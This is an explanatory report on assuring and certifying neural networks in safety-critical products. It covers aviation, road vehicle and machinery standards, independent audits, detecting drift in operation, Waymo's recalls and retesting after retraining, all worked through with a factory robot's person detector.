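Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and is factual and objective. Checking that evidence is factual and objective is easier than checking that it supports the claims. For conventional software, assessors can rely on lists of accepted techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety standards define no metrics for how effective those techniques are. Assessors therefore cannot use the lists to judge whether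 a new technique for neural networks is equally effective.

A safety argument can have good evidence for every claim and still omit a hazard. Developers used AMLAS for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. The developers had to return to the hazard analysis, on which every later stage of AMLAS depends.

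One reply to these criticisms is to write counter-arguments, often called defeaters, into the assurance case. Engineers state what would make each claim false, then refute that counter-argument, change the design, or leave the doubt visible in the case.

| Claim about the train | Possible counter-argument | How to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector misses fewer than 1% of people | All 300 encounters involved the same three people in orange vests | Repeat the test with many people in ordinary clothes |
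| The test conditions represent the ODD | The testers avoided nights with heavy rain | Compare the sampling record with weather data |
| A report from 600 m away is early enough | Wet leaves increase the stopping distance to 770 m | Test the brakes on slippery rails, or lower the speed limit |

Listing doubts about a safety argument directs attention to what could be wrong, but engineers can list only the doubts they think of. They may also choose ones that are easy to refute, so someone with no stake in the result should contribute some of the doubts.

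Independent assessors can do this, and the safe.trAIn project gives some idea of how well it works. The TÜV companies were partners in the project, yet TÜV NORD criticised the evidence. Test data arrived late, so the final safety case was available only near the end of the project and the assessors had little time to review it. TÜV NORD also expects assessments of machine learning to depend less on conformity with rules and more on individual expert judgement, which would make the results depend more on who the assessors are. Developers could test a review by planting known errors in a copy of the argument. If the assessors found only six out of ten planted errors, they probably missed some real ones too.

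## Certification schemes for aviation, road vehicles and machinery

Assessors can judge safety arguments more consistently if they share rules on what evidence is enough, but most of those rules for neural networks are still drafts. Aviation has made the most progress. European and American aviation regulators have told applicants what evidence they expect and have begun applying those expectations to real products. Carmakers have a published specification that is not legally binding, and part of the equivalent document for machinery was still a draft in April 2026.

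### EASA and the W-shaped process

Aircraft developers usually draw a project as a V. On the way down, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and each piece of software. On the way up, they test the software, then the systems, then the aircraft. The European regulator, EASA, adds a second V for the neural network, and Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the two together form a W. The table applies the W to a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft.

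| Stroke of the W | What the developers do | What they have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down | Set requirements for the network, collect and label images, train the model | The images suit the intended conditions, the labels are right, and records link each model version to its raw data |
| Up | Test the trained model | It performs well enough on independent data, tolerates small disturbances, and has a quantified limit on how much worse it could do on new images |
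| Down | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | The conversion has not degraded its behaviour |
| Up | Test the converted model, then the whole system | The system meets its requirements on the hardware that will fly |

The quantified limit is probably the hardest item to deliver. EASA's research project MLEAP found generalisation bounds inconclusive for deep networks, which camera systems need. Applicants can combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing, but for image networks the tests will have to provide most of the evidence.

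EASA also expects applicants to make the network's outputs understandable. Engineers and certification staff need to trace errors, for example with a heat map of the pixels that led to a detection. Pilots need to understand a warning quickly enough to act on it. If the network's internal logic remains unclear, EASA expects additional safety measures. The system must also record data for accident investigations and in-service monitoring.

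EASA classifies each application on two scales. One is the AI level, which describes how work is divided between the network and people. At Level 1 the network assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it can act with little or no human involvement. A network that stops a robot arm with nobody watching would be at Level 3.

The design assurance level (DAL) depends on the worst effect of a failure, from A for catastrophic to D for minor. EASA will initially accept neural networks only below level B, and only if developers train them offline on labelled data. Developers cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

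None of this is yet a finished regulation. In April 2022, EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition, which an authority adds when its existing rules do not cover a new technology. It refers applicants to EASA's guidance for Level 1. In March 2024, EASA extended the guidance to Level 2 in a 283-page concept paper. The agency describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but its staff can refer to it in the formal record of a certification project.

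EASA then published its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. Public comments on the first closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA (2026) has also released a third version of the concept paper for comment. It explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

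Applicants therefore have to agree much of the detail with EASA project by project. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends that regulators first ask applicants for the system's intended function, its limits, its data sources and the evidence that it works. One suggested question is what the system should not be used for. If all their images show adults, the robot's makers would have to answer that their detector must not be used in a hall that children visit.

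### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual products and plans to generalise later. Applicants follow the existing certification rules wherever they can. Where a neural network does not fit those rules, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution and record it in an issue paper, which sets out how a particular novel design can comply.

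Collins Aerospace used this route for a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins first described the network, its ODD, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The agreement covers several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

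An agreed way to comply is not an approved product, and Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at DAL D, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. It also avoids the main problem of perception, because a conventional algorithm computes the same quantity, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input and check the network against it. The robot's developers depend on annotators because no algorithm can supply the right answer for a photograph of a crouching worker.

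In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them for aviation, but they also fit the robot:

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible evidence for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Share of labelled workers that the network finds |
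| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | Tests with ordinary workers, and with smoke that the ODD excludes |
| Expected error | Error when the network is in use | Miss rate on a random sample from the hall |
| Level of confidence | Statistical quality of the result | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
| Sensitivity | Change in output after a small change in input | Whether camera noise makes the network lose a worker |
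| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Images of every posture and kind of lighting in the ODD |

The list mostly covers the finished network and its data, so an applicant who had an excellent development plan but had not measured the network's error would satisfy almost none of its items.

General policy is developing slowly. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. The developer of a camera system would therefore have to negotiate its own issue paper.

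### Where ED-324/ARP6983 stands

A company that wants to sell aviation equipment in both Europe and the United States may have to prove its safety twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could rule out neural networks. European and US regulators accept the same standard, DO-178C, for conventional software. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

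In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft of the standard, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic control. It applies only to networks that learn from labelled data and do not change in use. It also stops at DAL C, or the corresponding levels for ground systems, so developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard analysis puts at DAL A or B. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, and the committee is preparing separate reports on both. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second edition.

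The target publication date for ED-324 has slipped from June to December 2026. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

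The committee has also postponed the accompanying use cases, which are worked examples, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. If both dates hold, applicants will have the standard six months before the use cases.

After publication, each regulator still has to recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted way to comply. EASA needs the standard in time for its own rulemaking and wants it to keep covering air traffic control. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the resulting network. In its presentation, the committee partly answers this objection by describing safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors. But an applicant might still have to provide the FAA's six kinds of evidence on top of what the standard requires.

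### The first candidates for approval

The aviation product closest to the robot's detector is the Swiss company Daedalean's camera system for detecting other aircraft. EASA and Daedalean published their first joint report on design assurance for neural networks in March 2020, and a second joint project ran until May 2021. Daedalean then applied for approval of two versions of the system, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both at Design Assurance Level (DAL) C.

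AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported in June 2025 that delegations from EASA and the FAA had spent several weeks at Daedalean's offices and completed two of four "stage of involvement" audits. Regulators normally use these audits to examine, in order, the plans, the development, the verification and the finished product, so the two remaining audits would have covered most of the evidence on how well the system works. Approval was due by the end of 2025.

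Neither regulator appears to have announced that approval since. In January 2026, Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and said that civil aviation work would continue alongside faster development for defence (Destinus, 2026). The change of owner and priorities could be delaying certification, but the audits could equally be the cause.

Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to go to systems that warn pilots when an aircraft is about to overrun the runway, followed by traffic-detection systems.

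All these systems advise or warn a pilot, who can also look out of the window or at other instruments. If Daedalean's detector misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it. A first approval at DAL C would show that regulators can accept a camera-based neural network as an aid to a pilot. It would be much weaker support for the robot's detector, because nobody else is there to notice the crouching worker and stop the arm.

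### Road vehicles: a specification without an approval

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It applies to AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds and covers both the malfunctions in ISO 26262 and the functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448. A single camera network can injure a pedestrian through either kind of problem:

| What goes wrong | Type of problem | Older standard | Covered by ISO/PAS 8800? |
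| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network never learned to recognise crouching pedestrians | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 | Yes |
| The software swaps the red and blue channels | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 | Yes |
| A flipped bit in memory changes a weight | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 | Yes |

Developers still need the older standards for the rest of the vehicle. The network's developers refine the safety requirements they receive, choose an architecture, build the dataset, train the network and test it. They also analyse what could still go wrong and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. After release, the manufacturer watches for new problems and returns to an earlier step if it finds one.

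Vehicles can also depend on external equipment, such as a roadside camera that reports pedestrians or a server that collects data from the fleet. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the vehicle's interaction with such equipment but not the equipment's development. If the camera's neural network misses a child, the carmaker has to consider the effect on the car, while the camera's maker needs separate guidance or can use ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference.

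ISO/PAS 8800 describes how developers can argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It sets no universal miss rate below which a pedestrian detector is safe, so two manufacturers could both follow it and reach different thresholds. An assessor therefore has to examine the reasoning behind each one. The specification is provisional, and ISO has already marked it for revision. The provisional version of ISO 21448 took about three and a half years to become a full standard. At the same pace, a full standard based on ISO/PAS 8800 would appear in mid-2028.

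A manufacturer that follows the specification must still meet legal requirements before selling a car. In the EU and many other markets, the model needs type approval. A technical service tests sample vehicles against the legal requirements, and a government authority then approves the model. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards.

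Type approval has legal force, but physical tests alone are weak evidence about rare misses. If a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian in all 20 staged approaches, the result rules out only miss rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, even if the approaches are independent and typical of real traffic. The evidence that developers collect under ISO/PAS 8800 could support a much lower figure, but outsiders see it only if the manufacturer hires an assessor or an authority asks for it. A claim that a vehicle "conforms to ISO/PAS 8800" is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows who checked it.

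### Machinery: what a certificate covers

Makers of industrial robots have less guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by usage level and technology class, is a technical report and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. National standards bodies can still demand substantial changes at the committee draft stage.

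In the meantime, the robot's makers can have the conventional parts certified under existing standards, but they have to agree with the certification body on how to assess the network. Another body might ask for different evidence.

This makes certificates for AI-based protective devices easy to misread. Suppose two cameras are certified to performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. In one camera, a conventional program stops the robot arm whenever anything enters the danger zone, and a neural network only warns the maintenance team when the lens is dirty. In the other, the network decides whether the object is a person and can cancel the stop. Both manufacturers could advertise a certified safety camera with AI, but only the second camera depends on a network to recognise people.

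The two cameras need very different evidence. The manufacturer of the first camera mainly has to show that the network cannot interfere with the conventional program. If ten people an hour approach the arm, the second camera can miss at most one person in ten million to stay within a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million independent approaches without a miss.

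A buyer should find out which safety function the certificate names, whether the network can prevent a stop, and under what conditions the certified level applies, because the integrity level on the label does not show any of this.

### Independent audits

Certification companies can also audit a network against their own criteria. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the catalogue of criteria that TÜV AUSTRIA has developed since 2019 with Johannes Kepler University Linz. It covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. For a robot with a camera, secure software development would include protecting the model file from tampering, and ethics and data privacy would include what happens to its pictures of workers.

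The functional requirements are the core of the catalogue and include its acceptance test on independent random samples. Auditors also examine the team's competence, how it collected its data and built the model, and how it will monitor the system in use. They have audited several systems already in production and used what they learned to expand the criteria.

Schweighofer and colleagues name four common pitfalls from these audits. The table shows how each could appear in the robot's evidence.

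| Pitfall | Possible form in the robot's evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Data leakage | The same workers appear in the training and test images |
| Inadequate definition of the domain | "People in the hall" does not specify whether visitors in wheelchairs count |
| Neglected bias | A good average hides frequent misses of people in dark clothing |
| No control of distribution drift | Nobody has to check whether the hall still resembles the test images |

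A network could have all four problems and still pass its developers' test, so an auditor who read only the test report would probably miss them.

The white paper comes from a company that sells such audits and its partners, so it is not neutral evidence of the audits' value. A stronger test would be to give the same network to several audit teams and compare their findings. A certificate based on the catalogue has no special legal status yet. When the white paper appeared in September 2025, the EU's AI Act still lacked a detailed scheme for assessing conformity, and TÜV AUSTRIA had designed its criteria to anticipate one.

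### Trusting the process or the result

All these schemes combine evidence about the development process with evidence from tests, but they differ in what happens when one kind is missing. Suppose a supplier offers the robot's makers a network that has passed a large, independent test, but nobody knows who labelled its training images or how. Under learning assurance, the missing records would block approval, whereas an assessor who relied entirely on outcome tests would accept the network.

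Supporters of outcome tests can point out that the network's errors, not gaps in its records, injure workers. Nobody has measured how much most development steps reduce the miss rate, and a team can follow every step and still produce a poor detector. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, contributor Ford argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. A test on fresh images also does not depend on the developers' account of their own work.

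The case for process evidence is strongest where failures are too rare to measure. For large aircraft, regulators usually associate each DAL with a maximum failure rate per flight hour. The last column applies the rule of three from the acceptance test.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
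| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would collect the hours needed for DAL C in one year. They would need 100 years for DAL B and 10,000 years for DAL A. Developers could collect the DAL C hours faster by running the network on recorded flights, if they know from transponder data or radar where the other aircraft were.

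Process evidence is therefore essential at DAL A and B, but EASA does not yet accept neural networks at those levels, and ED-324 will not cover them. At DAL C and D, where applicants are seeking approval for the first products, tests can provide much of the proof. This supports the FAA's objection to the draft standard, at least for its first edition.

Process evidence can also reveal that a requirement is wrong, an advantage that does not depend on rare failures. A test can only show that a network meets its requirement, and in the British study of control-system incidents the requirement was often wrong. If the robot's makers forget that people sometimes crawl under the arm to retrieve a tool, their test will not include anyone crawling. Even a scheme based on outcomes therefore needs someone to review the hazard analysis and the definition of the domain. TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue includes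 such a review, so the remaining dispute is mainly about records of data collection, labelling and training.

Researchers could help settle that dispute with an experiment in which many teams build a person detector for the same kind of factory. Half the teams would follow learning assurance in full, and the others would work as they liked. Every detector would have to pass the same blind test. The researchers would then measure miss rates a year later and in other factories within the same ODD. A second random sample from the original factory on the same day would add little, because the blind test would already have measured performance there.

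If 25% of the freely developed detectors exceeded the permitted miss rate in the later measurement, but only 5% of the others did, researchers would need about 50 detectors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They could then leave out steps, such as a second check of the labels, to find out which ones matter. If the two groups did equally well, regulators would have good reason to require fewer records and more independent testing at DAL C and D. The experiment could not answer the question for DAL A or B, where the failures of concern are so rare that almost certainly none would occur in either group.

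## Collecting data and detecting change in operation

Whichever approval scheme the robot's makers use, their evidence applies to the factory as it was when they collected their images. The lighting, work clothes or walkway may change over the following years, and dust will settle on the cameras. The model's miss rate can then rise even though the model is frozen. Developers therefore keep collecting data after delivery to detect such changes and to prepare the next version of the network.

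### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift can start in the hall, in the rules about whom the robot must protect, or in the camera.

| What changes | Example | Do the images change? | Do the right answers change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | The factory adds a night shift, so more images are dark | Yes | No |
| What the inputs mean | The arm must now also stop for forklift drivers, whom annotators had labelled as part of the forklift | No | Yes |
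| The sensor | A film of oil builds up on the lens | Yes | Sometimes |

Oil on the lens can change the right answer for an image. A thick film may hide a worker completely, so an image that looks like an empty hall may have somebody in it.

Some shifts make the robot more dangerous without affecting the network's performance. Schweighofer and colleagues consider a shift harmless if only the proportions of different groups change and the network still meets its minimum performance requirement for each group. This works when the requirement is set per person. But if 20 people an hour approach the arm instead of 10, the same miss rate per person causes twice as many dangerous failures per hour.

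### From a recording to the next dataset

Each of the robot's cameras takes 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift, far too many to label. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the car industry's usual solution, a loop called a data flywheel. Developers find cases the network probably got wrong, send them to annotators, retrain the network on the corrected data and install the new version.

For the robot, the loop could start with a program that always keeps the last 30 seconds of video in memory. It saves them when a trigger occurs, for example when:

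- somebody presses the emergency stop
- a box around a person vanishes for several frames and then returns
- the motion detector reports movement where the network reports nothing
- a runtime monitor raises an alarm

The robot then uploads the clip with the network's outputs, the model version, the camera settings and the reason for the recording. Compressing the video saves storage but removes detail, so the network may produce different outputs when developers replay the clip.

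Next, a program selects clips that fill gaps in the dataset or differ from the images already in it. A large network that would be too slow for the robot draws the first bounding boxes, and annotators correct them. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that such labelling networks make unpredictable mistakes, which makes human review slow. If the labelling network learned from the same faulty labels as the robot's network, both may miss a half-hidden worker. Unless an annotator notices, the clip then enters the dataset as an empty scene, and training on it reinforces the error.

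Finally, the developers add the labelled clips to a new version of the dataset, without splitting any clip between the training and test data.

### Why silent misses go unrecorded

A trigger needs some sign that the network has made a mistake. If the network detects a walking worker in 40 of 50 frames, the bounding box flickers and the program saves the clip. If it misses a crouching worker in all 50 frames, its output is the same as for an empty hall. Nothing triggers a recording unless another sensor detects the worker, somebody notices the miss, or the arm hits them.

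Triggered recordings are therefore a biased sample. They contain many misses that the network almost got right but few persistent ones, which are the most dangerous. The invented figures below show how this can mislead developers.

| | Good light | Dim light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who approached the arm | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| People the network missed | 9 | 10 |
| True miss rate | 0.1% | 1% |
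| Misses that triggered a recording | 6 | 1 |

The network is ten times as likely to miss someone in dim light, but six of the seven recorded misses happened in good light, so the developers might decide to collect more images in good light. They also cannot calculate a miss rate from the recordings, because the robot did not record the thousands of people it detected without difficulty.

A second sensor helps if it has different weaknesses. Abbaspour and colleagues note that cameras have trouble in low light, while laser scanners work day and night but perform poorly in fog, heavy rain and snow. Ultrasonic sensors would probably be unreliable for detecting people, because clothes absorb sound.

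Late detections are another useful trigger. If the network first detects a worker one metre from the arm, that worker has probably walked several metres without being detected. The video from the preceding seconds would show where. This trigger still misses people the network never detects.

To find people the network missed, the robot can save clips at random moments for annotators to label everyone in them. Developers can estimate the miss rate only from a random sample like this, but labeling it is expensive. If the network misses one person in 1,000, annotators have to label about 3,000 independently sampled people for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. Developers can use the triggered clips for training, which benefits from additional difficult cases, and keep the random ones for testing.

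### Comparing old and new images

Labelling takes time, so developers can also compare the new images with the original ones directly. The simplest comparison uses averages, but very different sets of images can have the same average, and even the same variance. Suppose half of the original images had a brightness of 40 and half had a brightness of 60. Of the new images, an eighth have a brightness of 30, three quarters have 50 and an eighth have 70. Both sets have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, yet one in eight of the new images is darker than any original image.

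The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect this change. For every brightness value, it compares the share of old images at or below that value with the share of new ones. At a brightness of 45, for instance, the shares are 50% and 12.5%. If the largest difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the test indicates a shift.

This works for one number per image, but an image has millions of pixel values, so Schweighofer and colleagues first use a neural network to condense each image into a shorter list of features. Developers can then test each feature separately and apply the Bonferroni correction, which for 100 features lowers the significance level of each test from 5% to 0.05%. They can also use a single test that compares all the features together.

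A shift in the images may be harmless, for example if the factory has repainted a wall. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend a spot check, in which developers label a fresh sample and measure the network's performance on it. This can reveal a large drop in performance but not a small absolute rise in a very low miss rate. If the miss rate has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 300 people will contain no miss about three times out of four.

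### What the distance between two sets of images guarantees

There is a mathematical limit on how much harm a change in the inputs can do. It uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one set of images. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Schweighofer and colleagues quote the following bound:

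|old error rate − new error rate| ≤ total-variation distance

The bound holds only if the true labelling rule is unchanged, meaning that every image still has the same right answer.

Suppose the share of dark images rises from 10% to 20%, while the dark and bright images themselves look the same as before. The distance is 0.1, because dark images have replaced bright ones in a tenth of the total. In the worst case, the network is wrong on every dark image and right on every bright one, and its error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If it is wrong on 1% of dark images and 0.1% of bright ones, its error rate rises only from 0.0019 to 0.0028. The bound allows a rise more than 100 times larger than this, which nobody can rule out from the images alone.

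The bound is therefore of little use for a safety function. If the permitted error rate is 1 in 100,000, a distance of 0.1 would allow the error rate to rise to about 1 in 10. To guarantee a rise of no more than 1 in 100,000, the distance would have to be at most 0.00001, or about three of the 288,000 images in a shift. Developers could not measure such a small distance with a practical number of images. To be reasonably sure of seeing even one image of a new kind that made up 1 in 100,000, they would need as many images as for a direct test of the error rate, so the comparison would save only the labelling.

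The bound also fails when the meaning of an image changes. In the forklift example, the images stay the same, so the distance is zero, but the network now misses every driver. Developers can treat a large distance as a reason to check the network, but a small one does not show that the network is still safe.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a field measurement with a threshold that developers attach to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, they know which part of the argument to re-examine. For the robot, the indicators might include:

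| Claim in the assurance case | Field measurement | What a violation could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most ten people an hour approach the arm | Entries per hour | The calculated hourly failure rate is too low |
| Nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s | Highest measured speed | Two metres may be too short a stopping distance |
| The network detects people before they come within two metres | First detections inside two metres | The network misses people more often than claimed |
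| The motion detector catches most people the network misses | Share of known misses common to both | A common cause is defeating both channels |

Entries and speeds are easy to measure, but the last two indicators again depend on finding the network's misses. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same difficulty. Its automated truck must not drive in heavy snowfall, so the assurance case includes the claim that the truck correctly detects snowfall. The indicator for this claim is the false-negative rate. The truck cannot measure this rate by itself, because it has no record of the snowfall it failed to detect. Its operator would need independent data, such as readings from weather stations along the route.

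Developers also have to allow for chance variation when they choose the threshold. Suppose the assurance case allows an average of two late detections per robot per month, and the developers investigate if they count six or more on one robot. If the true average is still two, they will have a false alarm in 1.7% of months, or about once in five years. If the average doubles to four, the count reaches six in only 21% of months, so they need almost five months on average to notice. If they instead combined the counts from ten robots and investigated at 31 or more, they would usually notice a doubling in the first month, with about the same risk of a false alarm. These figures assume that late detections are independent.

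After a violation, developers analyze the root cause. According to Loba and colleagues, they may find that only the threshold or an assumption behind it was wrong, and recalibrate the threshold. In more serious cases they have to change the product, for example by narrowing the ODD or adding a sensor, and update the argument to match. If the argument came from a reusable pattern that omitted an important claim, they should also correct the pattern. Changing the threshold takes the least work but is the easiest response to misuse, because developers could loosen it just to clear the violation. They should avoid this for the same reason that they should not lower a requirement until their network passes.

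*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) covers the period after deployment in a separate part of the assurance case. It examines this period under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the robot, one counterargument under "measurement" would be that the recording triggers cannot detect silent misses.

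### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had to reconsider its safety assumptions several times. The first case followed a software update in August 2025 that introduced a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had determined that they were in the bus's way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records that Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. The streets and the buses had not changed, so comparing camera images from before and after the update would probably not have revealed the problem.

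Perception failures were part of the cause in the second case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs, and cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes those events to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both.

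| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, after which Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area, after which Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
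| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available. The recall report gives no results from a retest. It also omits the number of construction zones the cars had handled correctly, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate before or after the update.

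*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the autumn events led to a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from them. In some of these events, the cars failed to recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article on the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened the operating limits on 6 November, but the three further entries happened three days later. It has since stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

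At least 15 of the 24 known entries happened on three days. Engineers should expect such clustering from a systematic fault, because every car that meets the same closure runs the same software. A threshold calculated for independent events would therefore be misleading.

Trips are a poor measure of exposure for the same reason. Waymo provides about half a million trips a week, so the eight entries between 1 October and 6 November correspond to roughly one in 330,000 trips, although only some of those trips used freeways. Two weeks without an entry would be weak evidence of how the cars handle unusual closures if few occurred in that time, even though the rule of three would seem to rule out a rate as high as one in 330,000. Waymo would have to count the closures its cars encountered, including the ones they failed to recognise, perhaps by comparing their routes with road authorities' records.

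The other recall in November involved a mistake that an image-by-image count could miss. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that something then temporarily hid the officer from view, and the car was involved in a collision. Tiền Phong adds that the car had set off again without permission. An annotator who labelled only what was visible in each image would have recorded no missed detection while the officer was hidden. An indicator for this hazard has to measure whether the car obeys the signal until the officer releases it.

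Regulators are now asking for evidence that the fixes work. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the school-bus update because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Citations are also a triggered sample, because someone has to witness and report the violation. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California will reconsider its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

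## Retraining and retesting the network

Waymo has to show that its corrected software handles closed lanes. The robot's makers likewise have to show that their network detects people each time they retrain it, because the new version is untested and may miss people whom the old version detected.

### Which evidence lapses

An acceptance test evaluates a network with one set of parameters. Retraining changes millions of them, and nobody can calculate from those changes which people the retrained network will fail to detect. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore conclude that modifying a certified model invalidates the guarantees from its statistical tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models, describes this loss of certification as a greater obstacle to updating a deployed model than the computing time.

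Some evidence remains valid after retraining, and developers carry out an impact analysis to identify it. They check whether each claim in the assurance case depended on the old parameters. The table covers the case where the robot's new network has the same structure as the old one and runs on the same computer.

| Evidence | After retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis and miss-rate threshold | Still valid, unless the new images show situations that the analysis left out |
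| Hourly rate of flipped bits | Still valid, but a flipped bit may now have different effects |
| Miss rate and proofs of stability | No longer valid |
| Runtime monitor that reads the network's internal values | Needs new training and testing, because those values have changed |
| Share of the network's misses that the motion detector catches | Needs a new measurement, because the network misses different people |

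*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed framework for robots, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. On that view, developers have to justify every earlier result they want to keep. They can use an impact analysis to identify which tests to repeat, but not to predict the results.

### Better on average, worse somewhere

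Suppose developers run both versions of the network on recordings of 10,000 people approaching the arm. The old version misses 100 people and the new one misses 80, but the old version detected 50 of those 80.

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version detects | 9,850 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Old version misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

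*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate here is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The new model also corrects 70 of the old model's errors, so the result changed for 120 people, although the number classified correctly rose by only 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as favourable to the new model as 70 to 50 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

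The 50 people may also have something in common. If 500 of the 10,000 were crouching, and the number missed among those 500 rose from 20 to 50, the miss rate for crouching people would have risen from 4% to 10% while the overall rate fell.

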